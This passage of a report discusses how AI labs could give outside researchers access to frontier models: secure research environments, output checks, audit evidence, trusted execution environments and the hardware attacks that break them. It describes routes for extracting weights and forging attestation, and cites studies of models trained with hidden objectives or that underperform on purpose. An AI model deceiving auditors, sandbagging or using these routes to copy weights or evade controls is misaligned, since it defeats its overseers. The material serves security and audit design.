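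Even summary statistics need limits. An average over one token of one conversation is just that token's activations. A lab could require every average to cover at least 1,000 conversations, but a researcher could request the average over 1,001 conversations, then over 1,000 of them, and work out the activations for the missing one from the difference. The lab therefore has to check each request against everything the researcher and her collaborators have already received.

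### How secure research environments work

The closest established model for hosted AI research is the secure research environment, which hospitals and statistics offices use to give researchers access to sensitive records. Approved researchers log in to a system that holds the data, analyse it there, and take away only results that somebody has checked. People in Britain often call this a trusted research environment. It relies mainly on staff and access rules and, unlike a trusted execution environment, needs no special chip.

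Many of these environments follow a framework called the Five Safes. Oldfield and Green (2024), in *SACRO*, list them as safe people, projects, setting, data and outputs. For an AI lab, they could mean:

- **People:** the lab vets the researchers and trains them in its rules.
- **Projects:** somebody approves the question before the work starts.
- **Setting:** the work happens on a system with no open route to the internet.
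- **Data:** the researcher gets only the model versions and functions that her project requires.
- **Outputs:** somebody reviews the results before they leave.

Researchers don't always have to log in. *Clinical Course, Outcomes, and Risk Factors of Myocarditis and Pericarditis* describes a study of heart inflammation after a Covid vaccine in which each data holder converts its records into a common format. The study team then sends every holder the same scripts to run on its own servers and gets back only combined figures. The hosted probe experiment would work in much the same way, with a model in place of the patient records.

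The output check is the part labs would find least familiar. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a typical procedure. A researcher submits her files and confirms that they contain no identifiable information. A project controller reviews them and, if satisfied, releases them. The system logs each transfer and keeps a copy of every file, so investigators can later see which files left.

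In ERICA, the project's own chief investigator usually appoints the controller. That arrangement would be too weak for an unreleased model. NHS England uses an independent team. *The challenges of replication* reports that the Greater Manchester Care Record required a second analyst to check every export, but relied on training and had no technical means of enforcing the rule. The care record's next version is due to enforce an independent check.

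### Mistakes and delays

Two expert staff typically review each output before its release, and DARE UK's *SACRO* describes this as a significant expense that can hold up research. The project developed software that automates some common checks and marks results with traffic-light colours, but people still review the results.

Export checks can miss things. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* demonstrates three ways individual patients' data can leave in ordinary-looking files, including saved machine-learning objects and plain-text reports. Neither the size nor the format of a file reliably revealed the problem, and automated detection wasn't enough. In *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, an interview study from 2022, 15 of 22 participants knew of no gaps in their export checks. The others mentioned human error and researchers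 who could capture the screen. None of the participants knew of any software for checking algorithms that researchers wanted to take out.

That last gap would be a serious problem for an AI lab, because its researchers will often want to take out algorithms. A probe, for example, might be a file of 8,000 numbers, and a reviewer looking at the file couldn't tell if somebody had replaced them with 8,000 of the model's weights.

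The lab could avoid this by keeping the probe and releasing only a fixed table. A table of 50 results, each a whole number from 0 to 99, can carry at most about 42 bytes of information, whatever the encoding. Smuggling out the 130 gigabytes of the largest LLaMA would take about three billion tables. This protects weights very well but know-how much less, since one number is enough to reveal how many layers a model has.

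Getting into a secure environment can take longer than the research. A Scottish project to link administrative records had spent 34 months on the process by June 2019 and still had no data, according to *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland*. In the Netherlands, approvals often take many months and data holders charge different amounts, according to *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions*. Official "access times" can understate the wait because they often run only until a committee approves the project, not until the researcher can use the data, as *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* points out. Some publicly funded studies never get everything they asked for, according to *The Road to Hell Winds On*.

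A frontier model could be obsolete after 34 months, so a lab that copied all of these procedures could make outside research pointless. But much of the delay in health research comes from needing several separate organisations to agree. A lab controls its own model, so it could approve a project in a few days.

The repeated checks may be a bigger obstacle. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* points out that researchers often have to rework an analysis many times, and that secure settings make this awkward. If a reviewer takes two working days to check each set of results and a study needs 30 rounds, the researcher spends 60 working days waiting. At Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level, an evaluator may get as few as 20 working days in total. Labs could let researchers see rough results inside the environment and fully check only the results they want to take out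 of it.

### Remote systems for studying internals

Some of the necessary software already exists. With NNsight, a researcher writes an experiment in ordinary code, for example to read the activations at layer 40 and set some of them to zero. Instead of running the code on her computer, NNsight turns it into a graph of operations and sends this to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service whose servers already have the model loaded. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) explains that running the graph on the server avoids transferring model internals in bulk. Many researchers can share one copy of a model. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible service for Europe.

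These services offer models with open weights, mainly to spare researchers the cost of hardware. They have no reason to protect the weights, which are already public. A lab with a closed model would have to limit what each experiment could return and make sure that an outsider's code couldn't attack its servers. It wouldn't have to start from nothing. Anthropic, for example, built an internal system called Garçon that lets its own researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster.

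### Does narrow access make audits weak?

Casper and colleagues made the standard objection to narrow access in 2024. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can find a prompt that causes a failure, but she can't show that no such prompt exists, because there are too many to try. She also can't test the model separately from its filters. A lab that knows her tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

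Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could ask hundreds of political questions while posing as a conservative or a liberal, and still not know how the model would answer the next one. If she found that no classifier could predict the user's politics from the model's internals, she would have much better evidence that the model wasn't tailoring its answers.

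Casper and colleagues object to limiting the functions available to auditors, but they did not insist that auditors hold the weights. A lab can address much of their objection while keeping the weights itself.

Newer evidence is mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, and the team with only API access did not. But the training data seems to have mattered more than the model's internals. The fastest team used an interpretability tool to search the data, and a simpler search would have worked too. The comparison was also imprecise, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and experience.

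*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) makes a stronger case for access to a model's internals. Its method changes a concept inside the model and measures the effect on the model's decisions. It often found substantial bias where tests of inputs and outputs had found little. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that when models underperformed on purpose, access to internals and to training helped auditors more than prompting did, although no method was reliable.

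In the largest comparison, however, a black-box tool worked best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The black-box tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. White-box tools helped on some of the easier models, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in one group, but one such tool made the agent considerably worse overall.

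Internals may still be useful. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools. The most effective tool in the study also needed permission to send the model raw text without the usual chat format. Labs don't always give that permission, and a lab that offered only a chat window would have ruled the tool out.

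*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it tests how the system will behave and carries fewer risks than deeper access. That seems right as a starting point. A lab could give most evaluators black-box access that includes raw text completion and versions without safeguards, and add fine-tuning or access to the model's internals when the research question requires it. An evaluator with only black-box access can report that she found no deception in 10,000 conversations, but she shouldn't conclude from this that the model has no hidden aims.

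The more awkward problem is who decides what a study needs. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers and found that the developers acted as gatekeepers, which let them favour research that suited their priorities or posed less threat to their business. A lab could refuse access to activations as unnecessary when it was really worried about what the researcher would find. Bucknall and Trager suggest leaving these decisions to a board that is independent of the company's own research.

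### The same access as staff

*Model access for third-parties*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that this approach is too cautious and that outside safety researchers should get the same models as a lab's employees. Its main argument is that if a lab keeps its best models to itself, its staff will use them to do research much faster than the people trying to check on them. The post cites one forecast in which AI would speed up software research 84-fold at the leading lab in February 2029, but only 9-fold for people whose models were three months behind. It concedes that the gap would probably be smaller for the work outsiders do.

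One reply to the post distinguishes between using a model and studying it. Somebody who wants help writing code needs a capable model that doesn't refuse too often, but doesn't need its activations. Equal access for this purpose requires only sampling, but a lot of it. An organisation that used an unreleased model for all its daily work would collect a huge number of answers, which is what distillation requires.

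The security case against equal access is that every additional person could leak something, and that a lab has less control over outsiders than over its staff. Casper and colleagues doubted that labs could give visiting auditors the same incentives to follow the rules as employees have. But they thought employees might be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because labs regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

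The added risk depends on how many outsiders there are and how careful they are. Suppose 1,000 employees have access and the lab adds 200 outsiders. If each outsider is as likely to leak as an employee, the expected number of leaks rises by 20 per cent. If each is five times as likely, the expected number doubles. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, in which six people work on company equipment, limits both the number of outsiders and the chance that each one leaks. It would be much harder to do the same for the dozens of organisations the post lists as possible recipients.

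The same reply gives another reason to expect the difference between staff and outsiders to shrink. As models become more valuable, labs will want systems that stay secure even if an employee is a spy. This will require fine-tuning and research tools that reveal less to their users, and labs could offer the same tools to outsiders with little extra effort. Outsiders might then have the same access as employees, partly because employees would have lost some of theirs.

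## How does a trusted execution environment keep weights from being copied?

Keeping the weights on a lab's own servers won't protect them from an employee who is a spy, because the spy may be the person who runs the servers. A lab has a similar problem when its model has to run in an evaluator's office or a cloud company's data centre. In each case, somebody the lab doesn't trust with the weights controls the computer that uses them.

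Ordinary encryption makes the weights file unreadable without the key, but the computer normally has to decrypt the weights before the model can answer a question. An administrator can then copy them from memory. Methods for calculating directly with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for running a frontier model. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes.

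A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is more practical. The computer decrypts the weights, but only inside a part of the hardware that the computer's operator can't read.

### From a locked chip to an answer

On a normal computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. In a data centre, the hypervisor, which lets several customers share one machine, can usually read everything in each customer's system. The processor blocks either from reading an enclave's memory, and it disables the debugging tools that would let somebody pause the enclave's program and look inside.

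Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. That makes it much easier to run ordinary AI software in an enclave.

Someone could still try to bypass the processor by reading the memory chips directly, so the processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys that key when the enclave stops. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the key stays in dedicated hardware that no software, including the cloud provider's, can read.

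None of this would help if the program inside the enclave sent the weights to the researcher, so the lab has to know which program is running. As the enclave starts, beginning with the firmware, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, up to the program that runs the model. The measurement is a hash, the same kind of fingerprint a lab could publish for its weights, so changing even one character of the program changes the measurement.

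The processor then signs the measurements, which is the basis of remote attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone who receives a signed report can use the certificate to check that it came from a genuine chip. The lab also sends a random number for the chip to include in its report, so that nobody can reuse an old report made while the machine was running the right software.

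A hash on its own proves only that the enclave is running some particular program. To learn which one, the lab needs the source code and a build process that always produces an identical file from the same source. The lab can then build the program itself and compare the hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose a substituted program by making this comparison and publishing the mismatch.

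Attestation becomes a way of protecting weights when the lab makes the decryption key depend on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with a security company, describes a design that works roughly like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores the file wherever is convenient. The decryption key stays in a key service, which holds keys and decides who may use them.
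2. The enclave starts and creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can unlock it.
3. The enclave sends the key service its signed report, which includes the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it locks the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
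5. The enclave unlocks the decryption key and uses it to decrypt the weights in protected memory.

All of these messages may pass through a computer that the researcher controls. She can block them, but she can't read the decryption key, because she doesn't have the enclave's private key.

The model then runs, and the program releases only the outputs its code permits. This might be every answer, or just a table of scores that has passed an output check.

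### Why the link to the GPU matters

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. If the processor decrypted the weights in its enclave and then sent them unencrypted to an ordinary GPU, somebody could copy them on the way or from the GPU's memory.

The better solution is a GPU with its own enclave, which NVIDIA's H100 was the first to offer. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU produces its own signed report to prove that it is genuine and in its protected mode. The processor's enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them. The GPU also turns off features such as memory dumps and performance counters, which could reveal what it is calculating.

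Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative for GPUs without these features, in which only the processor's enclave can communicate with the GPU. The data still crosses the link unencrypted, and they warn that the approach "is not airtight".

The biggest models need several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results that also need protection. NVIDIA's newer B200 encrypts this traffic (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Encryption takes time, and most of the slowdown from running a model in an enclave comes from these links, not from the calculations.

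### Three conditions for a key

Suppose a lab wants an evaluator to test a model on a server at her own institute. The model has 200 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the encrypted file takes up 400 gigabytes. The lab gives her the file and keeps the key. Its key service will release the key only if:

- the software hash matches the approved evaluation program;
- the date is no later than 31 March;
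- export is disabled, so the program can't write the weights anywhere outside the enclave and nobody can attach a debugger.

The key service can check the date on its own clock, but it can't inspect her server directly, so it relies on the signed report to confirm that export is disabled. The processor must therefore include the export setting in what it measures. If she could turn export on in an unmeasured settings file, the hash would still match and the third condition could not be enforced.

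On 3 March she starts the server, the enclave receives the key, and she runs her tests. Then she decides she wants to keep the model.

If a researcher adds a line that saves the weights to a portable drive and restarts the program, the hash no longer matches and the key service does not release the key. The same thing would happen if she only corrected a spelling mistake, which is a nuisance for a researcher who changes her experiments every day. One solution is to approve a general program that runs her scripts in a sandbox, a restricted area from which they can't interfere with anything else. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a sandbox in this way to run an auditor's code, and releases a single combined result.

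She might also try to change the program after it has received the key. The processor stops her from altering it from outside, but the approved software may contain a way in. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the chip had signed the hash. Reviewers have to check the software for such openings as well as for code that leaks the weights directly.

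If the lab discovers a security flaw in the program and releases a corrected version, it must also remove the old version's hash from its approved list. Otherwise she can start the flawed version, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

Nothing prevents her from copying the encrypted file. She could mail the 400-gigabyte file on a drive to a colleague at another institute, but the colleague couldn't read the weights without the key.

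But suppose he has the same kind of server and runs the same approved program. His hash matches, the date is valid and export is disabled, so the key service would send him the key. He still couldn't extract the weights, but he could use a model that the lab never approved him to use, which is onward sharing. The three conditions cover the software and the date, but not who runs the software or where. The lab needs a fourth condition, for example that the report must come from her particular processor. The key service can check this because each chip signs with its own key.

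The copied file also remains a risk after the study ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could store encrypted weights for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption.

She may still be able to use the model after 31 March. If she restarts the server in April, the enclave loses the key from its memory, and the key service won't send it again. But if she leaves the server running, the program still has the key, and the key service doesn't check the date again after March.

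The approved program must stop by itself when the user's permission ends. It shouldn't rely on the server's clock, because the user may be able to set it back. A simple alternative is for the program to request fresh permission from the key service after every 1,000 questions, and erase the weights if it gets a refusal or no reply. A user who unplugs the network cable can then ask only what remains of the current 1,000 questions.

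The lab can also log every key release and renewal, so it knows when the model is in use even though someone else owns the machine.

She can still keep every answer that the program legitimately gave her, as she could with an API.

### Whose machine should it run on?

In the example, the enclave is the only thing that stops the evaluator from copying the weights. Its role is quite different if the lab or a third party hosts the model:

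| Host | What keeps the weights from the researcher | What the enclave mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | They stay on the lab's servers, as with any API | Hides her tests from the lab and proves which model ran |
| The researcher | The enclave and the lab's control of the key | Makes it possible to run the model there without handing over readable weights |
| A neutral host, such as a cloud company | The host's access controls, and the enclave | Hides the weights and the tests from the host, and from each other's owners |

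When the lab hosts the model, ordinary remote access already keeps the weights from the researcher. The enclave mostly protects her test questions, which an API would expose to the lab. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into training for about half of the 31 models it examined. If she encrypts her questions so that only an attested enclave can read them, the lab can run her test without seeing it.

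She can also get proof of which model she tested. The enclave calculates a hash of the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in a signed report with the results. She can compare it with the hash of the model the lab says it will release.

The report doesn't prove that customers later get the same model. To prove this, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the lab publish the signed result in a public log and then serve customers from an enclave too. Each customer could check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one that received the published score. However, the lab would have to run its whole commercial service in enclaves.

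If the tests are hidden, the lab can't read the researcher's questions, so it can't notice if she stops testing the model and starts collecting answers to train another one. The lab would have to put limits, such as a maximum number of questions, into the approved program before the study begins.

A lab might also want an enclave on its own servers to guard against its staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the weights of the most dangerous models may need this protection from the start of training, so that even the company that owns a model can't read them directly. This would protect against a spy better than measures that apply only to outside researchers.

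Running the model on the researcher's own hardware suits an evaluator who can't send her data elsewhere, such as a government institute with classified test questions. It is the riskiest arrangement for the lab, because she has the encrypted file and unlimited time alone with the hardware to exploit any weakness in the chip. She also needs enough suitable GPUs, which many research groups don't have.

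Labs have been unwilling to risk giving outside evaluators readable frontier weights so that the evaluators can keep their benchmarks secret. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a lab has done so.

A lab and an evaluator can both send their encrypted material to an enclave hosted by a cloud company. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever sets up the enclave can switch it off but has no other special privileges. Switching it off could spoil an evaluation, but it wouldn't reveal anything. This seems the fairest arrangement for two organisations that don't trust each other, as long as the host is independent of both.

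### What people have actually run

OpenMined ran the first practical test, a tiny one, in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe using GPT-2, an old and openly available model, in place of one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave was on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the hosting was neutral.

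A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed the code, the enclave ran it, and only the researcher received the results. The enclave then shut down and deleted what it held.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 per cent of the total. People spent the rest of the time preparing the computation and agreeing to it. The pilot was a useful rehearsal, but it didn't show that a lab would trust an enclave with anything valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that all the material was public. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a lab would normally want to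 hide.

Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs on confidential inference presents a design for serving a model to customers from an enclave and explains what could go wrong, but it doesn't report results from a working system. It also doesn't cover fine-tuning or interpretability research.

Google was the first to put a commercially valuable model into one of these evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and that Google hadn't seen their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one evaluation, using questions that no model had ever processed, supplied by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other, with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean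 context. The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud.

The pilot also involved secret code. An evaluator wants to check that the lab's software won't send her questions out of the enclave, but that software may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts can use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two grids of numbers, for instance, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator could then be confident that code she couldn't read wasn't sending her questions anywhere.

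Some of Gemini's code depended on Google's private functions, and rewriting it to use only open ones would have been a major engineering project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect everything, and it accepted the arrangement knowing this. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation. The pilot was therefore much closer to a lab hosting its own model than to neutral hosting, and the claim that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. AVERI still had far more protection than an ordinary API would have given it.

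Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran a much larger test that was closer to what interpretability researchers need. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It read the model's activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and has an interest in its success.

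| Project | Model | Hardware | Scale | Were the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | One H100 | Small demonstration | No |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Four processor cores, no GPU | Small demonstration | No |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One H100 | Commercial model, but a lightweight one | Yes |
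| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight H200s | Frontier size | No |

Google's pilot protected secret weights and Pour Demain's handled a very large model, but none of these projects did both, and none placed a secret model on a machine the evaluator owned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use, and these pilots fit that description.

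Access to a model's internals is less developed than simple testing. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators measurements from inside a model without revealing its weights. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface is still a design that needs to be built and tested.

### How much slower is it?

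In an early test, Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 in an enclave without a GPU and got 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave itself therefore roughly doubled the cost, while not using a GPU raised it about 22-fold. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which probably explains part of why its accuracy on one general-knowledge test fell from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent.

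Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared protected and unprotected runs on one H100, a GPU with an enclave. With requests arriving at a fixed rate, protection reduced total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second (15.0 per cent) for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 994 to 820 (17.5 per cent) for one with 30 billion. They report 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the slower speed, which gives the extra capacity needed to make up the loss. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point.

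Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found much smaller slowdowns on the newer B200. On well-tuned systems, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. With standard software settings, the loss on a single GPU could reach 35 to 39 per cent.

The difference comes mainly from how often the processor has to send the GPU an instruction. Each instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because protected instructions travel through an encrypted channel. In a simplified language model, producing the next token for a batch of requests took 181 instructions. When the processor sent them one by one, protection increased the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the GPU replayed a recording of the whole sequence after a single instruction, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds,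 or about 4 per cent. Some of the slowdown that Wang and colleagues measured on the H100 may have had a similar cause, but they didn't investigate where the time went.

This shortcut doesn't work with the interpretability tool that Pour Demain used. The tool copies activations by running a small piece of code after each layer, and a replayed recording skips that code, so the processor has to send instructions individually again. As a result, protection added 33.4 per cent to the running time for GLM-5.1, compared with 6.7 per cent for plain question answering. A job that would take three days on an unprotected machine would take about four on a protected one.

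The interpretability tool caused more of the slowdown than the enclave did. In tests on another model, a run took 0.445 seconds with neither. Adding the tool raised this to 1.567 seconds, and adding the enclave as well raised it to 2.168. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version of the tool could use the slow method only for the layers a researcher wants to examine and keep recordings for the rest.

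A trusted execution environment is also likely to slow fine-tuning more than it slows answering queries. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10 to 13 per cent when they trained models on eight GPUs, because training sends so much encrypted traffic between the GPUs. That is still quite a small loss for a lab that would otherwise have to refuse access altogether.

Speed is no longer a good reason to reject enclaves for most evaluations. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle in their 2026 pilot, as in 2024, was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. They want approval to become almost automatic, like the padlock symbol that shows a website's connection is secure so that users don't have to inspect its certificates. That could work for a standard set of test questions, but a researcher with a new method would still need somebody to read her code.

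Very large models remain a technical problem. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes even at one byte per parameter, while eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. The model would have to run on more than one machine, and the traffic between machines would also need protection. Trask and colleagues list this as their next step. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure it, but they expect it to be harder than protecting a single machine. Encrypting the messages may not be enough, because the earlier OpenMined pilot's report warns that their timing could reveal proprietary details of the AI system even to someone who can't read them.

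## Who must be trusted when hardware enforces the rules?

An enclave lets a lab put its model on a computer whose operator it doesn't trust. The lab still has to trust the company that made the chip, and usually several other people too. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to AMD's system for protecting virtual machines, describe this as swapping trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". When the server is at an evaluator's institute, the lab depends on five things:

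| What the lab relies on | Who controls it | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The signing keys in the chips | The chip maker | An attacker signs a report for a program running outside any enclave, and the key service sends that program the decryption key |
| The firmware, the built-in software that sets up the enclave | The chip maker | An attacker reads the enclave's memory or changes its measurements |
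| The approved program | Whoever wrote and reviewed it | The program leaks the weights while its hash matches perfectly |
| The key service | Usually the lab | An attacker takes the decryption key without going near the enclave |
| Custody of the machine | Whoever houses it | Somebody attaches equipment that reads or alters the memory |

Asad and colleagues note that researchers have already extracted the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors by chaining several firmware flaws, and could then forge reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to do this using only software. Anyone with the secret can forge a report that a processor's firmware is up to date, so a lab would be safer refusing all reports from that generation.

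Using a GPU adds a second chip maker that must be trusted. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's protection depends on the processor's enclave, which holds the sensitive data first and configures the GPU. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's enclave therefore undermines NVIDIA's protection as well. NVIDIA also signs the GPU's firmware and runs the online service that checks its GPUs' reports. Much of the firmware is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to work out parts of the design from patents and by intercepting messages between components.

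### Cheap attacks on server memory

A server keeps most of an enclave's data in memory modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts this data, but someone who can open the server can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to observe or interfere with the traffic. Academic researchers have published several such attacks since 2025, including Battering RAM (The Hacker News, 2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, summarised an attack they had disclosed the previous October, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, described another this September.

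| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | Limited physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory | Secrecy and integrity of Intel enclaves; integrity of AMD's protected virtual machines |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access to a server with current DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Secrecy of Intel and AMD enclaves; Intel's attestation, and with it NVIDIA's |
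| DDRop | $159 in parts | One brief visit to a DDR5 server, and control of its software | Integrity of Intel and AMD enclaves; Intel's attestation |

TEE.fail exploits a trade-off in how Intel encrypts server memory. Intel's earlier enclaves on PCs had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel chose encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same output, which lets an observer look for patterns. Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to recover a key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could sign reports for unprotected programs running on any computer. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs with secondhand parts.

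Attackers ran AI software without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They forged an Intel report and passed off a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they didn't need to break into an NVIDIA GPU.

DDRop exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness. The processor can check that data in memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. The DDRop device silently discards some of the processor's updates to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this on Intel's TDX, which protects virtual machines, to make a virtual machine they controlled report the measurement of a trusted one.

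An evaluator who did this could get around the lab's conditions for releasing its key. She could start a program that saves the weights and have it report the approved program's hash. The date would be valid, export would appear to be disabled, and the report would come from the right processor, so the key service would send her program the key.

### Fixes and refusals

AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan to fix Battering RAM or TEE.fail, because its published threat model, the list of attacks a design is meant to withstand, excludes physical attacks. In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise kept its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption on existing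 processors with an update. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, excludes physically opening a GPU to probe its insides, but TEE.fail didn't require this.

The manufacturers can fairly reply that they published these limits in advance. But cloud companies advertise confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to every server. Asad and colleagues point out that the company that houses the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor, so a customer has to trust it with the hardware while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

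The record on fixes is uneven:

- **BadRAM**, disclosed in December 2024, used tampered memory modules to get at protected memory. AMD added a check at startup, and the attestation report shows whether it ran. Battering RAM gets round this check.
- AMD's newest processors hide even the encrypted data from the hypervisor. That stops a software observer from looking for patterns, but TEE.fail reads the same data from the wires.
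- Intel offers a stronger memory-protection mode for TDX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the DDRop team showed that they could read another customer's memory only in the default mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the stronger mode would still let an attacker forge the report of a machine they control.
- In August 2026 AMD disclosed a flaw that could let somebody with physical access run their own code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) puts this outside the threat model, but AMD had been releasing fixes since the previous November.

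So the out-of-scope label doesn't always mean that a manufacturer will do nothing. It mostly means that customers can't count on a fix.

Some attacks need no physical access, and manufacturers treat many of these as flaws to repair. AMD issued firmware fixes covering SEV-SNP in May 2026, but new attacks keep appearing. *Mior* (2026) is a software-only attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge reports on AMD machines. It misdirects data inside the processor during startup, as the earlier Fabricked attack did. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can recover data that a protected virtual machine leaves in an AMD processor's cache.

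### Why custody matters so much

If the server is in the evaluator's office, the equipment she would need to extract a frontier model's weights costs less than a laptop, while the weights may be worth billions of dollars. A lab should therefore assume that a determined evaluator could extract them. The enclave would still stop a careless researcher, or a thief who copied the encrypted file over the network. That protection may be enough for an older model, but it isn't enough for one too dangerous to release.

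When the lab houses the server, it could use the same attacks against the evaluator, either to read her secret test questions or to forge a report that it ran the model it plans to sell when it ran a safer one. She probably has less at stake than the lab would if the server were in her office, but the hardware gives her no way to rule out such an attack.

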